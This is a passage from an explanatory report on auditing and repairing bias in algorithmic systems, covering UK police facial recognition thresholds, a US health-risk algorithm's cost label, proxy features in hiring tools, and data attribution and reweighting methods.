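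The police had a valid concern. A search that misses a violent offender can leave other people in danger, and a match is only supposed to be a lead for officers to investigate. But the 56% and 14% figures count correct and false matches together, so they don't show how many real suspects the higher threshold missed. Some of the lost leads will have pointed to innocent people. To measure how many suspects were missed, the police could have run the original pictures from a sample of solved cases at both thresholds and counted how often the offender dropped off the list. They could also have kept the higher threshold for most searches and allowed the lower one for the most serious crimes, with a senior officer's approval.

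Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology becomes useful only if users accept its biases. The laboratory's results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the threshold.

### What the threshold does

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software in use, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. In this test, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold.

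| Threshold | People in the database whom it finds | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

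The best-known figures come from the row for 0.80. A score of 0.80 has meaning only for this company's software, and it is not an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. The laboratory analyzed this threshold because the differences between groups are clearly visible there. At 0.85, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

On these figures, the false positive rate for Asian people is 100 times the rate for white people. There is little doubt that a gap exists, but the ratio is much less certain. The standard error of the white rate is 0.04 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, as would happen if a single white volunteer accounted for all the group's false matches. One more such volunteer could have halved the ratio. The absolute rates are a better guide to the harm, and they are high for black women, for whom about one in ten searches for an absent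 person returns somebody else.

A false match puts someone in the database at risk, since police may investigate them as a suspect. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the pictures that police submit also affect who appears on the lists. The laboratory estimated who the top-ranked false candidates would be at a threshold of 0.70 if the people pictured had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people police arrest. Black women would be 9% of these candidates, compared with about 1% of the arrests it used, while white men would be 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. The shares of candidates would be different in the real database, which does not contain equal numbers from each group.

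Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false positives for every group, but it opens a gap in correct matches. The software then finds 97.9% of the Asian people in the database, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the black people. A missed match does little harm to the person in the picture, so for that person this gap is probably less serious than the gap in false positives. It may matter more to victims, if offenders tend to come from the same communities as their victims.

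The test also suggests that the police could have had a much better compromise. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2% and loses only 1.6 percentage points of correct matches. But the laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred CCTV picture is likely to score lower even against the right person, so the police may have lost more correct matches than the table shows.

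Nobody outside the police and the Home Office can settle this, because both refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's summary gives a success rate of over 99% "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's table, that figure is consistent with thresholds of 0.80 and below but not with 0.85, which suggests the threshold in use is below 0.85.

### Continuing with warnings while waiting for a replacement

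After the reversal, the police kept the software running and relied on staff to catch its mistakes. The Home Office says forces reissued their training and guidance, and that officers must always look for other evidence before acting on a match. This protects people only if the checks work, and the laboratory did not test them. It evaluated only what the software returns, before any correction by operators.

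The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, examined the checks and published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that officers in some cases relied on possible matches without enough further checks. Forces also did not always record their searches, and kept custody images that they should have deleted. The inspectors counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If that count is comparable with the earlier 56%, forces are not using anything close to the stricter threshold.

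Wilding and Boffey report that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. This is weak reassurance if forces do not always keep records. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights told the Home Secretary of allegations that facial recognition had led to the wrongful arrest of men from ethnic minorities, and asked how the government was tracking such errors (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). One of the alleged arrests took place after the laboratory's results came out.

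The police could also have updated the software. The database runs version 5.5, but Cognitec had already reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Because this claim came from the vendor, the police would have needed to test the new version first, but the laboratory already had the volunteers' photographs and a method.

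The Home Office instead chose a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the new software made no errors over a range of thresholds. Scores for pictures of the same person ran from 3,981 to 18,922, while the highest score between different people was 3,051. At any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981, such as 3,500, the software finds everybody who is in the database and returns nobody for those who are not, so there is no disparity in errors.

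Differences reappear at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 2,212, the false positive rate is 2.0% overall, 3.8% for black women and 1.5% for white people. This gap is still far narrower than Cognitec's at a similar overall rate, and the laboratory did not find it statistically significant.

A perfect result on this test does not guarantee one in use. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of finding a close look-alike. Poor pictures would also lower the scores of true matches. Both effects narrow the gap between 3,051 and 3,981, and the laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. A trial on real police pictures is needed before anyone can say that the disparity has gone.

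That trial had not begun by March 25, 2026, when Jones (2026), in *Police*, told Parliament in another written answer that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and decide about its rollout afterwards. The government has committed £26 million to the new national system. Police were therefore still using the old software at that point, 18 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. According to CaraComp, the inspectors also found in November that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that forces were still using the Cognitec software during the inspection. It is unclear whether they have since switched to Idemia.

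### The Essex pause

Essex Police made the opposite choice with live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they pass and compare them with a watchlist. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that the force paused its deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator's audit began. The pause spared passers-by those risks. The force gave up any arrests the cameras would have produced, but officers could still look for wanted people in the usual ways. As of March 2026, only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology briefing office. Pausing it is therefore much easier than pausing a national database that every force searches.

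The evidence in Essex was less clear than the evidence on the national database. Researchers at Cambridge found bias in a field test with 188 actors, but another assessment contradicted their finding. Two competent tests of this size can easily give different results. If 188 people were split into two equal groups, each person passed the camera once, and the software recognized about half of them, the gap between the groups would have to reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 40 people in the smaller group, it would have to reach about 17 or 18. A real gap of ten points could therefore show up in one test and not in the next. Field tests also include bad light, odd angles and crowds, which a test on stored photographs leaves out.

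A later test that finds no significant bias does not cancel an earlier finding of bias unless it was large enough to detect a gap of the same size under similar conditions. Essex was right to pause while the two results conflicted, since pausing did it fairly little harm and a wrong match on the street can lead police to stop someone immediately. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist who is suing the Metropolitan Police, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after that force's cameras misidentified him.

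Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition after a software update. An update can reduce a disparity, but earlier tests, favorable or not, apply to the old version, so the case for resuming use depends on tests of the new one. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the ICO has since recommended that every force routinely test for bias from the technology's design, its training data or the make-up of the watchlist.

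### Removing a function

Sometimes the harm comes from one output, and the institution can disable that output while the rest of the system keeps running. In 2015 the Google Photos app labelled a picture of two black people as gorillas. Google apologized and blocked the app's labels for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys. Wired found the block still in place in 2018, and so did the New York Times in 2023, when a search for gorillas failed to find pictures of real ones. It is unclear whether Google has lifted the block since.

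The block was a reasonable first response because it immediately protected people from a grave insult and affected few users, since few need to search their photographs for gorillas. But it left the underlying classifier unchanged, and once nobody could see the bad output, Google was under little pressure to repair it. The temporary measure lasted at least eight years. Google faced a similar choice in 2024 and paused Gemini's generation of images of people, which users were much more likely to miss.

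Blocking a function is less suitable when that function matters to the group the block is meant to protect. For example, if a speech recognizer makes too many errors with one accent, disabling it for people with that accent would prevent the errors but also deny them the service.

### Who should be able to stop a system

In the national database case, the organizations that wanted the software's results also had the power to restrict it. Jones told Parliament that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the chiefs' council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The Home Office's *Police*, another written answer, describes the department as the system's provider and the forces as its users, who must assure themselves that they are meeting their equality duty. Each body could therefore point to the other's role. Ministers first heard of the bias in October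 2024, the same month the police abandoned the higher threshold.

Outside regulators could not intervene because they did not know about the bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the ICO learned of it only in the week before the statement, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office had received the draft findings about 20 months earlier.

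The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces plans for an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. William Webster, the independent commissioner for police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked who will judge whether a particular use of the technology works and is acceptable. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also calls for powers of audit and inspection. These would be essential because a body that relies on the police to report problems could be left uninformed, as the ICO was in 2024.

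A reasonable objection to giving outsiders the final decision is that they may not understand the consequences of a stop and do not have to face the victims of unsolved crimes. One way to deal with this is to make stopping easier than restarting. The system's day-to-day manager or an internal auditor should be able to suspend it at once. Restarting it, or loosening a restriction, should require the agreement of someone who does not benefit from the output. Users can then present their evidence about the consequences to that person. In a company, this could be a risk officer who reports to the board instead of to the head of sales or recruitment.

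### Writing the conditions in advance

The institution should write down its conditions for stopping and restarting the system before the audit, when it chooses the measure. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the UK's immigration enforcement agency has included accuracy thresholds in its rules for the technology.

The plan for Idemia's software is looser. In its *Summary* (2025) of that test, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and to monitor the service. It also says police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The human rights committee asked whether the police must stay within the settings that showed no significant bias. The summary's wording would not require them to.

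A firmer rule for police face searches might require a false positive rate of no more than 1% for any group and a success rate of at least 95% for people who are in the database. Cognitec's software would fail the first requirement at a threshold of 0.80, where the false positive rate for black women is 9.9%, and narrowly fail it at 0.85, where their rate is 1.2%. At 0.90 it would fail the second requirement because it finds only 91.9% of people. A threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 might meet both. Idemia's software meets both at a threshold of 3,500. If the police had adopted such a rule before September 2024, forces that disliked the higher threshold would have had to propose another one and show that it passed.

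The rule also has to specify the size of the test. The laboratory's figure of 9.9% for black women comes from 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a rate well above 1%, but a test of that size could not reliably distinguish 1.2% from 0.8%. If the institution cannot recruit enough people from a small group, the rule should specify in advance whether an inconclusive result keeps the system off. An inconclusive result probably should keep it off when the system's decisions can lead to arrest or the loss of benefits.

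For the invented hiring screener, the conditions could read as follows:

- **Stop:** recruiters take over within five working days if the gap in the share of qualified people recommended exceeds five percentage points and is statistically significant in a sample of at least 500 qualified applicants per group.
- **Restart:** the exact version that will go into use must bring the gap within five points on applicants who played no part in the repair, and it must also do at least as well as the recruiters for each group.
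- **Override:** anyone who keeps the screener running after it fails must record the reasons, the expected number of people affected and the date of the next test.
- **Expiry:** permission to use any temporary workaround ends after three months unless the risk officer renews it.

The numbers would differ for other systems, but the expiry date is worth keeping in nearly all of them, because both the Google Photos block and the police's continued use of the old software began as interim measures.

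## Auditing the training data for the cause

A data audit tries to identify the fault before anyone pays for new data, because bad labels and missing groups need different corrections. If recruiters marked group B unfairly, for example, adding thousands more of their marks would only train the screener to reproduce that unfairness more precisely. The auditor checks what the label measures, where the records came from and whom they leave out, how many examples each group has under each label, whether the features reveal group membership, what filtering removed, and which training examples contribute most to the disparity.

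The audit starts with the label because most of the other checks rely on it, and ordinary accuracy tests cannot expose a biased label. One such label went unnoticed in an algorithm that hospitals across the US used to choose patients for extra care.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals rely on commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Obermeyer's team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic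 hospital.

The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker by other measures, including blood pressure, diabetes and anemia.

The algorithm did not use race. Its training label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it predicted that cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a given score meant roughly the same cost in both groups. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting cost accurately led the algorithm to give black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Everyone in the study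 had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the cost gap, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features, again excluding race, and changed only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

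| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the black share of the highest-risk group. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much of the avoidable cost, the part a care program might reduce, as the model that predicted total cost.

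The same study also reports a larger rise in the black share, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation, not from a model retrained on a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise indicates how large the disparity was.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With this label and the same features and training process, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

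### What the industry did next

The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the algorithm, but it is unclear whether that version ever reached hospitals. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, names the developer as Optum and reports that the company called the study's conclusions "misleading", because health systems consider much more than cost when they select patients. At the hospital in the study, however, the additional information made little difference to the share of black patients enrolled. Of the patients doctors there chose to enroll, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health 26.9%.

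According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight leading insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the problem. Milliman, a consulting firm that sells risk models, tested two of its own on Medicare patients in 2020 and found no sign of racial bias under the study's definition. That is the right test, but a vendor's test of its own product needs independent confirmation.

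Comparing labels can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which its developers applied to the same three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of black and white patients. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. An institution could therefore compare several candidate labels before paying to relabel the full dataset.

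### Relabelling a sample blind

Some labels measure the right thing but do so less accurately for one group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of medical records that miss illnesses because patients received substandard care. It also warns that labels produced partly by software are especially likely to compound existing biases.

To look for such errors, the auditor draws a random sample from each combination of group and label, removes names and other obvious markers of group, and hides the original labels. At least two qualified people then relabel every case. Some disagreement with the old labels is normal, but corrections that mostly favor one group are a warning sign. Suppose reviewers look at 300 rejected applicants from each of the invented screener's groups and decide that 30 from group A and 66 from group B should have passed. The test from the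 bias audit gives a *z* of about 4, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, and the recruiters' original labels become the main suspected cause of the screener's discrimination.

Relabelling may not remove bias, because reviewers may share the recruiters' prejudices, and a CV that mentions a women's college still reveals the applicant's sex after the name is removed. Relabelling also cannot expose a bad proxy. If medical costs are a poor proxy for health needs, a reviewer who rechecks the bills will still arrive at the same costs. The auditor then needs a separate measure of what the institution cares about, such as the diagnoses and laboratory tests that Obermeyer and colleagues had.

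### Tracing and counting the records

For each batch of data, the auditor should find out who collected it, when and why, and what had to happen for a person to be recorded in it. Insurance claims leave out people without insurance and contain little about those who rarely see a doctor. Pymetrics used employers' current staff as its examples of success, which left out anyone earlier recruiters had rejected. Welfare agencies that train on past fraud investigations have records only of the people their staff chose to investigate. The auditor then compares the people in the data with the people the model will score, since a group can be common in one and scarce in the other.

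Counting examples by group alone can miss a shortage, so the auditor counts each combination of group and label. CelebA-Blond, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test repair methods, has plenty of men, but 94% of the pictures labeled "blond" show women. A model can do well on most of the pictures by treating signs of being female as evidence of blond hair. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* that ordinary training on these pictures produced a model with only 45.9% accuracy on its worst combination of sex and hair color.

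### Features that reveal the group

The auditor can test for proxies by training a second model to predict each person's group from the features the original model uses. If the second model does no better than guessing on people outside its training data, the features reveal little about group membership. If it correctly identifies the man and the woman in nine out of ten random pairs, deleting the column that records sex has hidden very little. The auditor can then remove the most revealing features and repeat the test to see whether the remaining ones still predict the group.

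Amazon's engineers ran into this problem with a recruiting tool. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) relied on five people familiar with the project, who said that a team began building the tool in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. Its models learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realized that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

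Engineers edited the models to treat those terms neutrally. But the models recognized some 50,000 terms, and they also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Several weak clues like these can together strongly indicate an applicant's gender. Suppose that five words, none distinctive enough to belong on a list of gendered terms, each appear on 12% of men's CVs and 8% of women's, independently of one another. Each word multiplies the odds that the applicant is a man by 1.5. If half the applicants are men, the odds for a CV that contains all five are about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

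The label was probably the deeper problem. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. If the tool rated applicants highly for resembling earlier ones, every word more common among men would raise a CV's rating a little, and deleting one such word would not remove the effect of the others. A label based on later job performance might have been better, though managers' reviews can be biased too.

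Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random, so the case does not clearly show how much deleting proxies can reduce discrimination. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they looked at the recommendations.

After finding a proxy, developers still have to decide whether to delete it. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* describes a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Journalists obtained the model's code and training data under freedom of information laws and found that it appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity. Speaking Dutch poorly is not evidence of fraud, so the city would have needed a very good reason to keep that feature.

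The choice is harder when a useful feature is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a medical risk score that uses family history, which records underreport to different degrees for black and white people. A version that ignored race underestimated black participants' risk. Including race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Deleting family history would discard useful information about everyone, so recording it properly is a better long-term repair.

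Retraining without a suspect feature shows whether the disparity shrinks, but not why the feature and the outcome are connected. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many causal explanations can fit the same data. The auditor therefore needs help from people who know how the institution works, such as the caseworkers who filled in the forms.

### Splitting a gap in errors into bias, variance and noise

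If the label holds up and one group still suffers more errors, the auditor needs to know whether to buy more data, record better features or use a different type of model. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a way to decide. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new sample of people from the same population. A group's average error then has three parts:

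$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in the narrower sense used here, is the error that arises because the typical model in this imaginary series differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that comes from which people happened to be in the training sample. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts, which can reinforce or offset one another.

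| Part that differs between groups | Usual reason | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few examples of one group, or more varied people within it | More examples of that group |
| Noise | The features predict one group's outcomes less well | New or better features |
| Bias | The type of model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |

The auditor cannot see these parts directly, but learning curves help to separate them. The auditor trains the model on larger and larger subsets of the data and measures each group's error on people outside the training set. Chen and colleagues found that the results usually fit a simple curve, where *n* is the number of training examples from the group:

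$$\text{error}_g(n) = \alpha_g\, n^{-\beta_g} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group grows. The second term, δ, is a floor made up of noise and any bias that more data will not remove.

Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5 for both of the screener's groups, and the floor is 10% for group A and 14% for group B. With 10,000 training examples, group A's error is 2 ÷ √10,000 plus 10%, or 12%. With 400 examples, group B's error is 2 ÷ √400 plus 14%, or 24%. Collecting another 9,600 examples from group B would lower its error to 16% and narrow the gap from 12 points to 4. The remaining 4 points come from the difference between the floors, so more data of the same kind would not close this gap.

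To find out what raises group B's floor, the auditor can refit the curves with a more flexible model. Noise does not depend on the model, so if the gap between the floors narrows, the old model was too simple. If the gap does not change, new features are more likely to help. Floors are hard to estimate from small samples, so the auditor should treat the split as a rough guide to the next experiment.

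Chen and colleagues tried the method on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap by 40%. But the fitted curves implied that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about four percentage points in missed high earners and about eight in false positives. The researchers then looked for the groups with the widest gap. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the men. One possible reason is that "manager" covers very different jobs. If so, a more detailed job category might help more than thousands of extra records.

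A small sample does not always explain why a model is less accurate for one group. In a study of 25,879 intensive-care patients, predictions of death in hospital were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, even though White patients made up 70.8%. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group, so an audit might start with what doctors' notes on those patients leave out.

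The method assumes that the labels are right, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels from its scope. An auditor who applied it to the health algorithm, with cost as the label, would probably have found little to repair, since the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients.

### Finding the examples that drive the disparity

A learning curve can show that the data are at fault without identifying which examples are responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular prediction. The obvious way to measure this would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but that is impractical with thousands of examples. The method from Jain and colleagues, who work at MIT, uses an approximation:

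$$\text{confidence in the right answer for person } z \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{training data}} \tau_i(z)$$

The number τ estimates how much training example *i* adds to the model's confidence in the right answer for this person. It is negative if including the example lowers that confidence. A tool called TRAK calculates τ by comparing how training on the example and on the person's case would each change the model's parameters.

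The auditor needs a separate test set with correct labels and known groups, but does not need to know the group of every training example. For each training example, the method averages the contributions within each test group, then combines the averages, giving more weight to groups for which the model does badly. If the weights are 0.73 for the worse-served group and 0.27 for the other, an example that contributes −0.02 to the first and +0.03 to the second gets a total of about −0.007. The method deletes every example with a negative total and retrains the model on the rest.

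The researchers tested this on four standard datasets. In each, a misleading clue, such as sex or the background of a photograph, tends to go with the label.

| Accuracy on the worst-served group | Ordinary training | Random deletion until groups are equal in size | Deletion by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or young (faces) | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not (faces) | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
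| Land bird or waterbird (photographs) | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (text) | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

On the age task, equalizing the groups required deleting 30,000 of 50,000 pictures, while using attribution required deleting only about 10,000. Attribution is not always much better than simpler methods, however. On the same task, sampling equally from every group during training worked just as well without deleting anything, though it requires knowing the group of every training example.

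The list of harmful examples may be more useful to an auditor than the retrained model. When Jain and colleagues examined the pictures with the worst totals, they found many labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as gray. Correcting a wrong label keeps the example in the dataset, whereas deletion loses it. If most of the flagged records came from one office or one year, the auditor would also know where to look for more harmful examples.

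The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The researchers typically trained 100 models, each on half the data, which amounts to roughly 50 full training runs before the final one. This is practical for a hiring model that trains in minutes but infeasible for a large language model, except perhaps on the much smaller dataset used in fine-tuning.

A variant works without group labels by looking for test cases whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training examples. In ImageNet, a large image collection, it separated photographs of a fish called the tench into those with people and those without. It may not separate groups that the law protects. Zewe reports in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that finding unknown biases this way would still take some intuition about which groups to look for.

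Verma, Ernst and Just (2021), in *Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy*, generate counterfactual pairs of people who differ in, say, race. They collect the pairs for which the model reaches different decisions and rank the training examples by their influence on those decisions. They then delete the highest-ranked 1%, retrain, and repeat until discrimination stops falling. In their invented example of seven past loan decisions, the model treated 26% of pairs differently. Deleting one unfair refusal cut that to 0.14%, but deleting the next example on the list raised it to 16%, so the model should be retested after each deletion. If the pairs differ only in recorded race, however, a model that never receives race will pass the test even if it relies heavily on postcodes.

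Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between attribution tools that estimate what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again, and tools that trace how each example affected one finished model. The results can differ because examples that come late in training have more influence. An institution needs the first kind of tool if it plans to retrain, and the second if it has to explain a decision that the old model made about a particular applicant.

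### Filters and withdrawn datasets at web scale

Auditors can't read all of the billions of pages or pictures used to train a large language or image model, but they can examine the rules used to select them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this for C4, a corpus that Google made from a copy of the web. Google had discarded every page that contained a word on a list of obscene and other "bad" words. The researchers estimated that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of those pages were not offensive.

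At those rates, a dialect that made up 1% of the pages before filtering would make up about 0.6% afterwards. The model would be trained on less of the dialect, and the filter would remove even harmless pages that contained a listed word. Developers can check for this by keeping a random sample of what each filter removes, estimating removal rates by dialect and subject, and having people read some of the discarded pages. They have to do this while building the corpus, because the finished corpus contains no record of the removed pages.

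Image datasets have more often come under scrutiny for what they included. MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020 after Birhane and Prabhu found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. In December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion images, after Thiel reported that it included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION released a cleaned version the following year. The cleaning was meant to remove illegal material, so it is no evidence that the remaining images represent women or ethnic minorities fairly. Withdrawing a dataset also does not change models already trained on it, so an institution that uses such a model should ask the developer which version of the data was used.

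Developers often treat the symptom rather than the cause. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly produced white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words like "black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, according to Biderman and colleagues. They argue that this left the underlying bias intact, and that developers should study how a bias emerges during training, when they could still rebalance the data. An institution that buys a finished model cannot intervene during its original training, but it can audit the data it uses for fine-tuning and require the developer, as a condition of purchase, to disclose the sources of the training data, the filters applied and how much each filter removed.

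## Choosing and checking fairness-aligned data

The term "fairness-aligned data" has no agreed definition. Here it means training data collected, corrected, weighted or written to reduce an identified disparity in models trained on it. Data can be fairness-aligned only for a named disparity, group and use. A set of CVs that narrows the gap between men and women in a hiring model may not help disabled applicants, or may be useless for a model that predicts who will stay in the job.

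The data audit should determine which kind of data the institution makes or buys.

| Kind of data | Cause it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | Too few people from a group, or only those whom someone selected | The new records repeat the old imbalance or the old bad labels |
| Resampled records | A link between group and label that comes from how someone collected the data | Copies add no information, and deletions lose some |
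| Reweighed records | The same, when the training software accepts weights | A real difference between groups disappears from the data |
| Corrected labels | Recorded answers that are wrong more often for one group | New errors replace the old ones |
| Counterfactual pairs | A model that reacts to a name or another marker of group | Other clues to group remain |
| Synthetic records | A small group that is hard to recruit from | A few real people's quirks become a pattern |
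| Data without harmful examples | Wrong or untypical records that drive the disparity | Too few records remain, especially for small groups |

Institutions may be too quick to buy more data about the missing group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged seven datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of its favorable labels to unfavorable ones, and varied how strongly the features revealed group membership, then tested the models on undamaged data. Missing records caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while bad labels combined with strong proxies could do far more harm. This makes sense, because a model can more easily learn a prejudice against a group when the features reveal who belongs to it. But the researchers treated the original labels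 as correct, even those in COMPAS, which depend on arrests. More data can also clearly help, as it did when Chen and colleagues enlarged their census sample, so an institution should look at its own learning curves before deciding whether to buy more.

### Collecting new examples

Making a model fairer by limiting what it may learn can reduce its accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness need not reduce accuracy if the institution is willing to pay for better data instead. However, Google's *Fairness*, a course for developers, warns that extra examples with the same imbalance probably won't help, and that collecting data may be too slow, too expensive or legally impossible.

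Some records are missing because of the institution's own decisions. *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle* (Scarone, 2026) simulates a lender that retrains its model ten times, each time learning only whether the applicants it approved had repaid. In data on Taiwanese credit card clients, 22.0% default, but by the tenth round defaulters made up only 17.1% of the training data. When the lender used the model's own guesses for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, the figure overshot to 26.8%.

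An accuracy test would have missed this. Training on those guesses gave the highest accuracy and recall of the seven strategies Scarone compared, even though it used no true outcomes for rejected applicants. A lender that knew every applicant's true outcome got lower accuracy than one that trained only on approved applicants. An institution that chooses its new dataset by accuracy alone could therefore choose the worst one.

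Scarone's remedy is to approve a small share of the applicants whom the model would reject and see whether they repay. Approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how badly past decisions had skewed the data. An employer could similarly interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. A lender should probably keep these loans small, since a borrower who can't repay suffers too.

### Reweighing and resampling

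An institution that cannot get new records can change how much each existing one counts. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example this weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

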